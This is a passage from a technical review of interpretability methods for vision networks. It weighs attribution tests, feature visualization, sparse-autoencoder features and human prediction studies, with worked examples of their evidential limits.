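The comparison covered four attribution methods. The simplest uses the gradient, which fails when the activation has reached a ceiling. For example, if a feature's activation is the smaller of x and 1, and x is 3, the gradient is zero, even though reducing x to 0 would switch the feature off. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference input, often a blank image, to the photograph. In the example, as x goes from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying that by the total change in x, which is 3, gives 1, the feature's full activation.

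KernelSHAP hides different combinations of squares and estimates each square's contribution from the results. AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers; VITAL's relevance weighting is based on the same propagation method. AttnLRP passes relevance backwards along the attention connections, so it can trace an activation on the floor back to the pills.

The experiments used a 24-layer CLIP transformer, with a separate SAE for each layer trained on 500 million patches from ImageNet. A feature that Han and colleagues named "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor in one image. CaFE traced this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Han and colleagues report that the feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. A "roaring face" feature also required a combination to become active, in this case eyes, a nose and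 an open mouth.

This evidence doesn't fully support the name "Despair". Pills and a frown could also suggest illness, or the feature may respond to this combination of objects without representing any emotion. Testing the feature on pictures of despair without pills, and of cheerful people with pills, would help distinguish these possibilities.

#### How common non-local features are

Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those they call non-local, whose most active patches did not match their effective receptive fields. They found few before layer 9, all active only on the class token, which does not correspond to any patch of the image. The share rose in later layers and peaked at about 14 per cent in layer 22, with features such as "knight in armour" and "three".

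The 14 per cent figure is a rough estimate. Even if the 100 features were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 22 per cent. The features may also be unrepresentative, because the researchers used Matryoshka SAEs. Wittenmayer and colleagues explain that the first features in this kind of SAE learn to reconstruct the whole activation pattern by themselves, so they tend to capture broad concepts, while later features add finer details. If the 100 inspected features came first in this order, the share among the finer features could be quite different. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the manual judgements were subjective.

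The 29 per cent figure in *Beyond Semantics* comes from an automated test on a different CLIP network. It counts all features that move when the context changes, including those close to their evidence. Both results suggest that a heat map is a good guide for most features but misleading for a substantial minority.

### The insertion test

An attribution score is only an estimate of a square's influence, so Han and colleagues check the scores by adding squares of the original photograph to a blank image, starting with the highest-ranked. They measure the feature's activation after each step. If the ranking is good, the activation recovers quickly, and the curve of activation against the number of squares has a large area under it.

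The following example uses four squares and invented numbers. In the full picture, the heat map ranks the squares floor, wall, pills, face, while attribution ranks them pills, face, floor, wall. The table shows the feature's highest activation at any position.

| Squares shown | Added in heat-map order | Activation | Added in attribution order | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
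| 1 | Floor | 0 | Pills | 2 |
| 2 | Wall | 0 | Face | 8 |
| 3 | Pills | 2 | Floor | 9 |
| 4 | Face | 10 | Wall | 10 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the area under the heat-map curve is 0 + 0 + 1 + 6 = 7, and the area under the attribution curve is 1 + 5 + 8.5 + 9.5 = 24. The largest possible area is 4 × 10 = 40, so the heat-map ranking scores 7/40 = 0.175 and the attribution ranking scores 24/40 = 0.60. The attribution ranking is much better because the pills and the face alone restore most of the activation.

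The curve does not show that the feature needs the combination, because the face could account for the rise from 2 to 8 by itself. Showing the face alone would test this. If the face alone gives an activation of 1, the two squares' separate activations add up to only 3, compared with 8 when they appear together, so most of the activation depends on the combination. Claims such as the one about the "Despair" feature need this test.

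In the real experiments, CaFE's rankings restored activation considerably better than the heat map's across the layers tested. AttnLRP did best of the four attribution methods. Attribution gave a modest improvement even for features whose heat maps were already in the right place. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), a follow-up, again finds AttnLRP best, with Integrated Gradients close behind. It renames the method Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation and describes the result as "attributional evidence", which is more accurate because only the insertion test, not the attribution, changes the image.

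However, a blank canvas with a few squares on it is also an unnatural image. CLIP learned from complete pictures, so its activations may change because the scene is missing or because the inserted squares have sharp edges. A feature for corners could respond to those edges. Both rankings use the same blank canvas, so comparing them is fairer than judging either by its absolute activations. The test may still favour methods that use a blank image as their own reference, as Integrated Gradients often does. This cannot explain AttnLRP's lead, because AttnLRP needs no reference image. Inserting the squares into several unrelated photographs would show how much the results depend on the canvas.

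### Blurring parts of aircraft

The reverse test keeps the photograph but removes the part thought to set off the concept. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network trained to distinguish 70 families of aircraft. The network's accuracy was 92.2 per cent. Its last activation map before the classification step has 7 × 7 positions, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 8,192 features took the 768 numbers at each position as input.

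Sharma chose eight features with recognizable themes, such as landing gear, cockpit regions and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, Sharma used the 50 patches that activated it most. One version of the test blurred only the square with the high activation, and another also blurred the surrounding 3 × 3 squares. As a control, Sharma blurred a randomly chosen area of the same image. Blurring creates fewer artificial edges than filling the area with one colour.

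| Average effect | Active square | Random square | Active 3 × 3 area | Random 3 × 3 area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the feature's activation | 0.310 | 0.033 | 1.578 | 0.286 |
| Fall in the correct class's logit | 0.478 | 0.080 | 4.503 | 1.074 |
| Predictions that changed | 1.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% |

Blurring the larger area reduced the feature's activation five times as much as blurring the single square. Much of what activated the feature therefore lay next to the square that the heat map highlighted. Convolutional networks have a milder form of the problem in transformers, because a position late in the network also receives information from outside its own square.

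The control has two weaknesses. First, when the chosen square lies at the edge of the image, part of the 3 × 3 area falls outside, so fewer squares are blurred. If every position is equally likely, a random area covers about 7.4 squares on average instead of 9. This difference is too small to explain why the logit fell four times as much when the active areas were blurred. Second, random areas can fall on sky or runway. The results therefore show that the active areas matter more than arbitrary ones, but not that they matter more than other parts of the aircraft that are the same size.

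The effect on the final prediction varied widely. For a feature linked to flap track fairings, the housings under an aircraft's wings, blurring the larger area changed 54 per cent of the predictions. For a feature linked to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737, it changed only 4 per cent, although the logit fell by 4.3. The classifier probably had enough other evidence for the 737, so counting only changed predictions would have missed the drop in the logit.

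The blurred areas contain more than the feature detects. Suppressing the features inside the network hardly affected its predictions, so blurring must also have removed other evidence that the classifier used. Sharma adds that blurring may produce images unlike those in the training set. Blurring also preserves broad shapes and colours, so a feature that responds to a large patch of red could stay active, and one that responds to out-of-focus backgrounds could become more active.

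### Exaggerating a feature in a photograph

Even when a heat map marks the correct area, it does not show which property of the area matters. Two features can be active on the same bird's plumage, one because a pattern is present and the other because the pattern is dense.

Feature accentuation makes the relevant property more visible by changing a real photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts an activation maximization search from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximizes

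s(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖,

where h is the activation pattern of an early layer. The first term strengthens the feature, while the second keeps the new image close to the photograph. The search works on waves instead of pixels and compares 16 randomly cropped and slightly noisy versions of both images at each step.

If the second term compares pixels directly, the search spreads faint patterns over the whole picture. If it compares a late layer, new objects can appear anywhere, because very different images can have similar activations there. Comparing an early layer allows clearer changes to details already in the photograph.

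Accentuating the class a network wrongly chose can help explain its mistake. A network had classified a picture of a barber's shop as a truck, and accentuating the "truck" class turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. In a picture of archery that the network had classified as a chainsaw, the orange-tipped arrows came to look like the handle and their grey shafts like the blade. A heat map could have marked the curtain or the arrows, but it could not have shown the resemblance that the network had apparently detected.

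The same search can make a photograph resemble something it does not show. When the researchers accentuated the "school bus" class in a photograph of an iguana, parts of the animal began to look like a bus, even though the class was among those the photograph suppressed most. Conversely, a photograph that already shows the feature at its strongest will hardly change. The amount of change therefore does not show how much of the feature was present.

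The method uses an attribution map as a mask, showing the changes only where the original photograph contributed to the feature. It sets the mask's scale from many photographs. Scaling each map separately would always make the strongest square fully visible, even in an image that contains almost none of the feature.

The accentuated images for a class also produced activations throughout the network that correlated more strongly with those of natural images of the class than the natural images' activations did with each other. This makes it less likely that the accentuated images scored highly through activations unlike those of natural images, as ordinary feature visualizations often do. But an exaggerated image may correlate well with many others because it contains more of what they share and less of what makes each one unusual.

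In one experiment, participants chose which of two new images would activate a feature more. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time when a similar image was explained with accentuated images, 55.9 per cent when it was explained with the photographs that activated the feature most, and 50.3 per cent without an explanation. The test images were unlike those top photographs, which is where accentuation should help most. The practical benefit still appears small. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage (p = 0.021), but the gap between the two kinds of explanation is only 2.5 points, and each average has a standard error of about 5 points.

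### Decoding an edited feature

*From Activation to Intervention* makes a similar comparison without searching for an image. It changes the SAE feature's activation in the patch tokens and uses a trained decoder to turn the edited tokens into a picture. If z is the feature's activation at a patch, w its decoder vector and h the patch token, the edited token is

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw.

Setting γ to 1 leaves the feature unchanged, while higher values strengthen it and lower values weaken it. The method edits only the patches where the feature is most active, choosing enough of them to cover at least 80 per cent of its total activation.

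Photographs with high and low activation suggested that one feature responded to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the tail's position or to whether the bird was flying. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter in the decoded pictures. An AI model predicted activations more accurately in seven of eight tests when it was given such pictures as well as the photographs. With DINOv3, for example, accuracy on a collection of birds rose from 73.0 to 74.8 per cent. It fell from 76.9 to 76.2 per cent on ImageNet, possibly because the broader categories made the photographs informative enough on their own.

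When the researchers fed the decoded pictures back into the network, the feature's activation changed in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time. A picture can therefore change convincingly without the intended change in the feature's activation. Measuring the activation again for each picture would identify the misleading ones.

### Masking everything else

Feature isolation leaves the important details of an image unchanged and hides the rest. Leap Labs' *Leap Interpretability Engine*, a commercial tool for image classifiers, searches for a mask that keeps the parts of an image that support a chosen class. Its documentation compares this to a heat map of important pixels. The search adjusts the mask step by step and penalizes fine patterns so that the mask does not break up into scattered dots.

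The tool can also apply the mask to a synthetic image. If an image made for one class also activates another, the mask shows which details the two classes share. Running the network on a masked real photograph shows whether the remaining parts are enough for the class. A heat map only ranks the areas and doesn't show how many of them the network needs together. In the four-square example, a mask for the invented feature would have to keep both the pills and the face to preserve most of the activation.

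The same search could use an SAE feature's activation as its target, but Leap Labs describes it only for class predictions and doesn't measure how well it works. The smallest successful mask can also leave out relevant parts of the image. If either of a cat's eyes is enough to activate a feature, the mask will keep only one, and a viewer may wrongly conclude that the other doesn't matter. Running the search again with the first eye covered would find the second.

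## Whether people can predict activations from synthetic images

To test whether an image explains a unit, we can check whether people who have seen it predict the unit's response to new images better than people who have not. For example, a viewer who decides from a mask that a cat's second eye doesn't matter has made a prediction that new pictures can disprove. Ratings of clarity, like those in VITAL's user study, and recognition of metamers cannot replace this test, because a clear picture can still suggest the wrong feature.

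### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on channels inside a network. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks saw two ImageNet photographs and had to pick which one activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly. The other activated it very weakly. To help them choose, they saw nine other images that strongly activated the channel and nine that weakly activated it. These were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In a third condition, participants saw no helper images. The test covered 45 channels from nine layers.

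Participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without help, they were close to chance (50 per cent). They also reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, most of them new, the gap was wider, at 72 per cent with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs. When participants saw only a single strongly activating image, they scored 64 per cent with synthetic images and 73 per cent with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people.

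The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people mostly want to understand how a network responds to natural images. The synthetic images were also exaggerated, producing activations about ten times as high as the photographs did. This exaggeration is hard to remove, because when the researchers stopped the search at the photographs' activation level, the images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

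Participants can also succeed by elimination. If the weakly activating images all show corn, the test photograph with corn is probably the wrong choice, whatever the channel detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the activation range. People still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. Borowski's condition without help could not measure this effect, because it also removed the weakly activating images. Elimination does not explain the whole result, though, since people shown only one strongly activating image chose correctly 64 per cent of the time.

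### Covering part of a photograph

When people choose which of two different photographs activates a unit more strongly, they can be right for the wrong reason because the photographs differ in so many ways. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will still pick a dog over a car. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues prevented this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) by showing the same photograph twice, with a square covering a different place each time. If one square covers the dog's eyes and the other its back, participants can no longer choose correctly just by looking for a dog. They have to predict the effect of an intervention, so the task tests more directly whether they know what causes the activation.

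The researchers again used InceptionV1, with 18 channels. For each photograph, they tried a square of 90 × 90 pixels in every position and kept the two positions that left the channel's activation highest and lowest. Participants had to choose the version with the higher activation. Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions:

- nine synthetic images
- nine strongly activating photographs
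- five photographs and four synthetic images
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch
- no help

Participants were right 60 per cent of the time without help, 67 per cent with synthetic images, and 66 or 67 per cent with each of the other three kinds of help. All four kinds of help improved accuracy, but the differences between them were not significant. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers.

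Participants without help scored 60 per cent, which is high because covering the main object often lowers the activation most. Always choosing the version that hides less of the main object gives 63 per cent. Synthetic images raised participants' accuracy by only 7 of a possible 40 points, or about a sixth. In the first experiment with two photographs, they raised it by about 32 of a possible 50 points.

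The task may explain part of the weak result. A large square can cover several features at once, and for some photographs the activation differed little between the two positions. Accuracy tended to be higher when the difference was larger. But these problems affected photographs and synthetic images alike.

Synthetic images did not beat photographs in the covering task, where they should have had an advantage. Their supporters argue that they isolate the cause of an activation, while photographs also show whatever usually accompanies it. Strongly activating photographs are therefore the better first choice for someone who only wants to predict responses to ordinary pictures. The photographs did lose the lead they had in the first task, which fits the idea that they had helped people partly by matching whole scenes. Both studies used the 2017 method. Newer methods such as MACO and VITAL did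 better than it in their own user studies, although VITAL improved prediction only modestly.

### Larger and newer networks

Larger networks might be easier to understand because they have more units, so each concept could have its own unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks. The smallest was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million.

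With photographs to help them, people scored about 80 per cent for every network, and they scored no higher for any other network than for GoogLeNet. Photographs also remained more helpful than synthetic images. Adversarial training made ResNet50's synthetic images clearly more helpful, but still much less helpful than photographs.

These scores depended on extreme test images. For two networks, the researchers replaced the most strongly activating test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply when people had photographs to guide them, and fell close to chance when they had synthetic images. Synthetic images may therefore help people recognize the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, but be almost useless for inputs that activate it slightly less.

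#### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing every unit of a large network on people would be far too expensive. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) uses a program to choose between the two test photographs instead. The program compares each one with the strongly and weakly activating photographs, using a measure of visual similarity fitted to human judgements. Suppose the first test photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating photographs and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, and the second has 0.35 and 0.4. The differences are 0.3 and −0.05, so the program picks the first. A unit's score is the average probability that the program gives to the correct choice.

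Across units, this score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human answers allows. The program also predicted which units would be easy or hard, and results from 236 new participants confirmed its predictions.

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. A ResNet50's score rose steeply during the first of 100 passes through the training images and then declined. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones. In an exploratory comparison, they found no systematic difference between SAE features and the original units, whereas people had done better with SAE directions in Colin's 2024 experiment.

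Because the program relies on overall resemblance, it can underrate a unit if the photographs that activate it most strongly share one property but otherwise look different. A person who understands the property could still sort those photographs correctly.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports a partly different pattern, using its own computed measures of interpretability. Vision transformers usually scored low, but so did smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. Whether accuracy and interpretability go together may therefore depend on the networks and the measure.

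Elimination also complicates the comparison. In the 2023 study, people scored 83 per cent for ResNet50 and 80 per cent for the vision transformer that Colin and colleagues later used in their control experiment. Subtracting the control results leaves a gain of about 26 points for the transformer and 23 for ResNet50, which Colin and colleagues treat as a reversal of the ranking. But the transformer's control score was lower, so it had more room for improvement. As a share of the remaining points, the gains are 26.4/46.4 and 23/40, both about 57 per cent, so the two networks are about equal on this measure.

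#### Pointing at a feature

Colin and colleagues asked people to click where an SAE feature would be active in a new photograph, so people could not answer by elimination. A click scores 50 if it lands on a spot with average activation and 100 if it lands on the strongest spot. The test covered six vision transformers. People scored 86.0 on a network trained on labelled images and 80.3 on a smaller version of it. They scored lower on four newer general-purpose networks: CLIP (79.7), DINOv3 (79.6), SigLIP (71.4) and DINOv2 (71.0).

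The scores had no significant correlation with performance on three vision tasks, although six networks are too few to rule out a moderate one. The scores had a correlation of 0.91 with how narrowly a feature's activation was concentrated in the image. Networks may therefore have scored differently partly because compact features are easier to point at. The experiment provides little evidence about synthetic images in particular, because participants always saw a MACO image together with nine photographs and their heat maps.

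### Descriptions by a multimodal model

Words can take the same test as images. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that reads text and images, to name SAE features:

1. Select images that activate a feature and images that do not.
2. Ask the model for a short description of what distinguishes them.
3. Give the model the description and up to 200 new images, half of which activate the feature, and ask which ones fit.
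4. Compare its answers with the feature's actual activations.

The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of images chosen by the model that activate the feature) with recall (the share of activating images that it finds). If the model chooses 80 images and 60 of them are among the 100 that activate the feature, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and

F1 = 2 · 0.75 · 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

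Guessing gives about 0.5.

The tests used computer-generated faces, microscope images of tissue and satellite images. Showing 24 examples instead of one raised F1 from 48.2 to 60.9 per cent for faces, from 64.3 to 68.1 for tissue and from 63.4 to 69.7 for satellite images. Strongly activating examples worked well for faces, but moderately activating ones were better for tissue and satellite images. One tissue feature responded to weak staining, and the images that activated it most could be empty slides, so a description based on them would miss the concept.

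#### Generated pairs

Activating images often share several properties, so the model may name the wrong one. Meissen and colleagues tried to remove such confounders by generating pairs of images. They took the vector that the studied network computes for an image, moved it along the feature's direction to a high and a low activation, and turned both versions into pictures with a diffusion model. Ideally, the two pictures differ only in the concept. A face might appear once with glasses and once without, so the model would not confuse glasses with a property such as age.

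The table gives F1 in per cent for different kinds of contrasting image, with GPT-4.1 writing the descriptions.

| Contrasting images | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random real images | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real images | 59.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated pairs | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Generated pairs helped slightly with faces, but on tissue and satellite images they did worse than showing no contrasting images. Meissen and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of concept, since glasses can be removed from a face but it is unclear what a picture of open water should look like without the water. Errors in the generated pictures could also contribute, since the decoded pictures in *From Activation to Intervention* often failed to change the feature's activation as intended.

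Even the gain on faces depended on which model wrote the descriptions. When Qwen3-VL, a smaller open-weight model, wrote them, generated pairs scored 64.7 and random real images scored 66.9. So far, then, there is only weak evidence that generated pairs help in general.

The researchers checked the score by fitting directions to facial attributes with known names. The true names scored 88.2 per cent, descriptions from generated pairs 87.5 and descriptions from random images 85.2. The true names scored below 100 partly because the fitted directions did not match the attributes perfectly. A good description can therefore score high, and the descriptions of most SAE features, which scored 60 to 70 per cent, leave a lot unexplained. This may be partly because some features have no short name.

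### Synthetic images as a source of hypotheses

Explanations have uses besides prediction. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not measure how well images help with other tasks, such as comparing networks. A researcher can also use a synthetic image to form a hypothesis and then test it on other pictures. The image is then useful if it suggests the right experiment, even if it would not help a crowd worker choose between two photographs. For example, the researchers could make sense of the photographs for the "diagonal composition" feature only after they had seen the synthetic images.

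Averages can hide differences between channels. In Borowski's first experiment, only four of ten participants were right about one channel with photographs, but nine of ten were right with synthetic images. Another channel showed the opposite pattern. These were the most extreme of 45 channels, with only ten answers per condition, but they suggest that the two kinds of image sometimes reveal different things.

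If so, showing both should help, but the mixture of photographs and synthetic images in the covering task was no better than either alone. The participants could not test their ideas with experiments, so the result does not settle whether synthetic images help researchers who can.

A good hypothesis also has to be right, and people are poor judges of whether theirs are. When Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2's features, although that network had the lowest score for pointing. Zhou and colleagues compared how closely their raters' descriptions of generated images matched, but matching descriptions can still be wrong because several people can make the same mistake.

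A fair test would compare two groups of researchers who run the same number of experiments on the same units, with both groups seeing photographs but only one also seeing synthetic images. If that group's final descriptions better predicted the units' responses to new images, this would show that synthetic images are worth using as a source of hypotheses.

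## Why a strongest image does not determine what a unit does

Suppose the synthetic image for a unit shows fur, and a researcher concludes that the unit is the network's fur detector. This conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The image excites the unit more than any other image does.
2. Photographs excite the unit for the same reason as the synthetic image.
3. The network uses the unit for that purpose, for example to recognize dogs.

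Each premise can be false even if the earlier ones are true. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) present evidence against the second premise and prove a theorem about how little follows from the first.

### Whether the image is the strongest

A single photograph with a higher score refutes the first premise. Geirhos and colleagues found photographs that scored slightly higher than the synthetic image for some units of an adversarially trained ResNet50. But in InceptionV1, Borowski's synthetic images scored far higher than the photographs.

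No search can prove the premise, because no search covers all images. Even if a search found the true maximum, the argument could still fail, because the other two premises could be false.

### Whether photographs excite the unit for the same reason

Suppose a unit adds the activations of an eye detector and a wheel detector. A close-up of a face gives 10 + 0 and a picture full of wheels gives 0 + 10, so the unit has the same value for both, and the difference is visible only in the earlier layer. If the search for a strongest image ends at the wheels, the researcher will misunderstand why the unit responds to faces.

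Geirhos and colleagues looked for such differences in InceptionV1. They chose class units in the last layer because each unit's label identifies what it should respond to. They used the method from *Feature Visualization* to make ten synthetic images for each of ten random classes. They then compared the activation patterns of these images, layer by layer, with those of photographs of the same class.

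The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the units from most to least active and ignores the size of their activations. If one image gives three units the values (5, 1, 3) and another gives them (50, 2, 9), the order is the same and the correlation is 1. Exaggerated activations from a synthetic image therefore don't lower the correlation, as long as the units keep the same order.

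Two comparisons between photographs set the scale. If s is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class and d is the average between photographs of different classes, a correlation of v becomes

(v − d) / (s − d).

A result of 1 means the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does.

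Through the first two thirds of the layers, the result was close to 0. So in these layers, an image made for a cat class would resemble cat photographs about as little as a photograph of an aeroplane does. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

Synthetic images look unlike anything in the training data, but ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain why the network processes them differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with NINCO, a collection of photographs of things that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. Two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing produced much more similar activity inside the network than a synthetic image and a photograph of its class did, except in the last few layers.

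#### How much the comparison proves

The result is strong evidence that these images do not show how InceptionV1 processes photographs from start to finish. It is weaker evidence about why a particular unit activates.

The scale exaggerates small differences in early layers, where two photographs of cats are hardly more alike than a cat and an aeroplane because the layers respond to edges and colours at particular positions. If the correlation is 0.32 between photographs of the same class and 0.30 between photographs of different classes, a synthetic image with a correlation of 0.31 scores 0.5 and one with 0.30 scores 0. An ordinary photograph of another class also scores 0, so that score doesn't mean that the network processes the synthetic image differently from all photographs. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good synthetic image may differ from photographs in its low-level features.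 Their objection is strongest for the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects and should respond more similarly to images of one class.

The comparison also counts every unit in a layer equally. Suppose only 5 of a layer's 100 units influence the class unit strongly. A synthetic image could match photographs on those 5, and so excite the class unit for the same reason, but still have a low overall correlation because the other 95 differ. A more direct test would multiply each activation by its influence on the class unit before comparing the images. VITAL uses a similar relevance weighting when it builds an image.

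An image can also pass the comparison and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs of cows all show grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would activate much the same units as the photographs, yet a researcher would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. They therefore call the comparison necessary but not sufficient.

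### Prototype Generation: synthetic images with natural activations

The comparison covered one network and one way of making images, so a different search might do better. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) report that theirs does. They work at Leap Labs, the company behind the masking tool described earlier. Their search maximizes a class logit, as usual, but changes the pixels directly instead of working with waves. It starts from an image for which the network gives all classes about equal scores, penalizes large differences between neighbouring pixels, and applies much stronger random changes than *Feature Visualization* did. These include rotations of up to 180 degrees and shifts of up to half the image.

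They made images they call prototypes for 11 random ImageNet classes in ResNet-18 and InceptionV1. For each class, they averaged the activations of 100 photographs and measured how closely the activations of other images matched this average. The table shows the mean rank correlation over all layers.

| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
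| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The prototypes were closer to the average than the photographs were. The older method did far worse in the three examples that Tagade and Rumbelow show for ResNet-18. Its images scored 0.33 for "mosquito net", 0.22 for "Alaskan malamute" and 0.31 for "flute", while the prototypes scored 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54. All three of the older method's images matched their class less well than a photograph of another class typically does.

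This answers the objection that synthetic images necessarily activate a network unnaturally. The failure in InceptionV1 was at least partly due to the 2017 method.

It does not fully establish the second premise, even for these 11 classes. Geirhos and colleagues compared synthetic images with individual photographs, whereas Tagade and Rumbelow compared them with an average, which may not match any photograph. If half of a class's photographs give two units the pattern (2, 0) and the other half give (0, 2), the average is (1, 1). A prototype with that pattern would match the average perfectly but activate both units together, which none of the photographs does. Prototypes come closer to the average than real photographs do, which may be a sign of such blending.

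Tagade and Rumbelow also used the similarity measure to choose the search settings. They tried 125 combinations of random changes and kept the one whose image had the highest rank correlation with photographs. This is a limited problem because they chose the settings using only one class, goldfish, in ResNet-18. Goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, and the same settings worked in InceptionV1. But a high score on this measure was still the aim of the method, so it is weaker evidence than a high score on a measure not used in the design.

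VITAL's images raise a similar issue, because Görgün and colleagues' method matches their activations in a few layers to natural ones. This matching ignores position, whereas rank correlation compares each position separately, so a VITAL image could still have a low rank correlation with photographs.

#### Predictions from two prototypes

Tagade and Rumbelow also used prototypes to predict ResNet-18's mistakes, which tests the prototypes in a way that similarity scores cannot. The prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognize gowns better on lighter-skinned people. They collected 50 pictures for each group. Accuracy was 72.5 per cent for lighter-skinned people and 60 per cent for darker-skinned people. With so few pictures, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

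The second prediction has better support. The prototype for "mortarboard", the flat academic cap, showed much less of a face than the one for the gown, which suggested that a face would push the network towards "academic gown". Photographs showed an effect in that direction. Accuracy was 92.3 per cent for mortarboards without a face and 70.5 per cent for mortarboards with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 without a face to 0.25 with one. Tagade and Rumbelow do not report how many photographs they used.

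A single prototype may still miss other features of a class. A later version of *Prototype Generation* adds a term that makes the images in a group differ. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) suggests that larger groups are probably necessary to find a deliberately planted feature when the network has learned many natural features for the same class.

All these experiments concern class units, whose purpose is clear because the network's answer is the class with the highest score. The third premise is uncertain for units inside the network, which neither the path comparison nor the prototypes covered.

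### Silent units

Geirhos and colleagues call a unit silent if no image in the whole training set activates it. Such a unit can still have a clear synthetic image, because its incoming weights combine the detectors of the previous layer. For example, it might compute

max(fur + stripes − 20, 0),

where "fur" and "stripes" are the activations of two earlier units. If the two never add up to more than 15 in a photograph, the unit is always at zero. But a search that can push each of them to 30 will produce a picture of striped fur with a score of 40, and nothing in the picture reveals that the score is out of reach for photographs.

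For such a unit, the first premise can be true while the other two are false. No training photograph excites it, so the synthetic image cannot excite it for the same reason a photograph does. Its activation on these photographs is zero and stays zero when a later layer multiplies it by a weight, so the unit contributes nothing to the network's answers on the training set, and deleting it would leave them unchanged.

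Running the training images through a network shows whether it has silent units, which none of those images activate. These units show that a synthetic image can reveal what could activate a unit without revealing what the unit does. The same problem can occur less obviously in active units, if photographs activate them only weakly or later layers make little use of them. A silent unit might also become active for an input unlike the training images, so its silence on those images does not prove that it can never matter.

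### Outgoing connections

A unit's activation depends on the layers before it, and the effect of that activation depends on the layers after it. Suppose a unit for fur has an activation of 5 on a photograph, and three networks differ only in the weight connecting this unit to the class "dog".

| Weight to "dog" | Contribution to the "dog" score | Role of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +2 | Evidence for a dog |
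| −0.4 | −2 | Evidence against a dog |
| 0 | 0 | None for this class |

Activation maximization produces identical pictures in all three networks if it starts from the same random image, because the search uses only the unit's score s(x) and its gradient ∂s/∂x, and neither depends on the weights after the unit. A better image prior or a more thorough search therefore cannot recover information about those weights.

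A unit usually has many outgoing connections, and their weights can have different signs. A wheel detector may raise the score for "car" and lower the score for "boat". "Wheel detector" is then a fair description of its input, but "it recognizes cars" leaves out its effect on the "boat" score.

Later layers can also respond to a range of activations that the strongest image does not illustrate. If a unit has the value u, two later layers can compute

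u − 2 · max(u − 2, 0).

This rises to 2 when u is 2, then falls back to 0 when u is 4. In such a network, a moderate activation has the greatest effect and a strong one has none, so an image that maximizes u would show a case where this part of the network gets no signal. The architecture of trained networks allows them to use activations this way, but this example doesn't show whether they often do.

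Reading the weights can show what a unit does if it is directly before the output. An earlier unit's effect passes through many layers, so a researcher has to change its activation and see how the output changes. Suppressing a feature can have little effect even when its theme is clear, as in Sharma's aircraft network.

### What the two extremes allow us to predict

The least demanding use of a unit's strongest image is to predict how the unit responds to other images, without claiming anything about causes or purposes. Geirhos and colleagues prove that even these predictions have no general guarantee of being correct.

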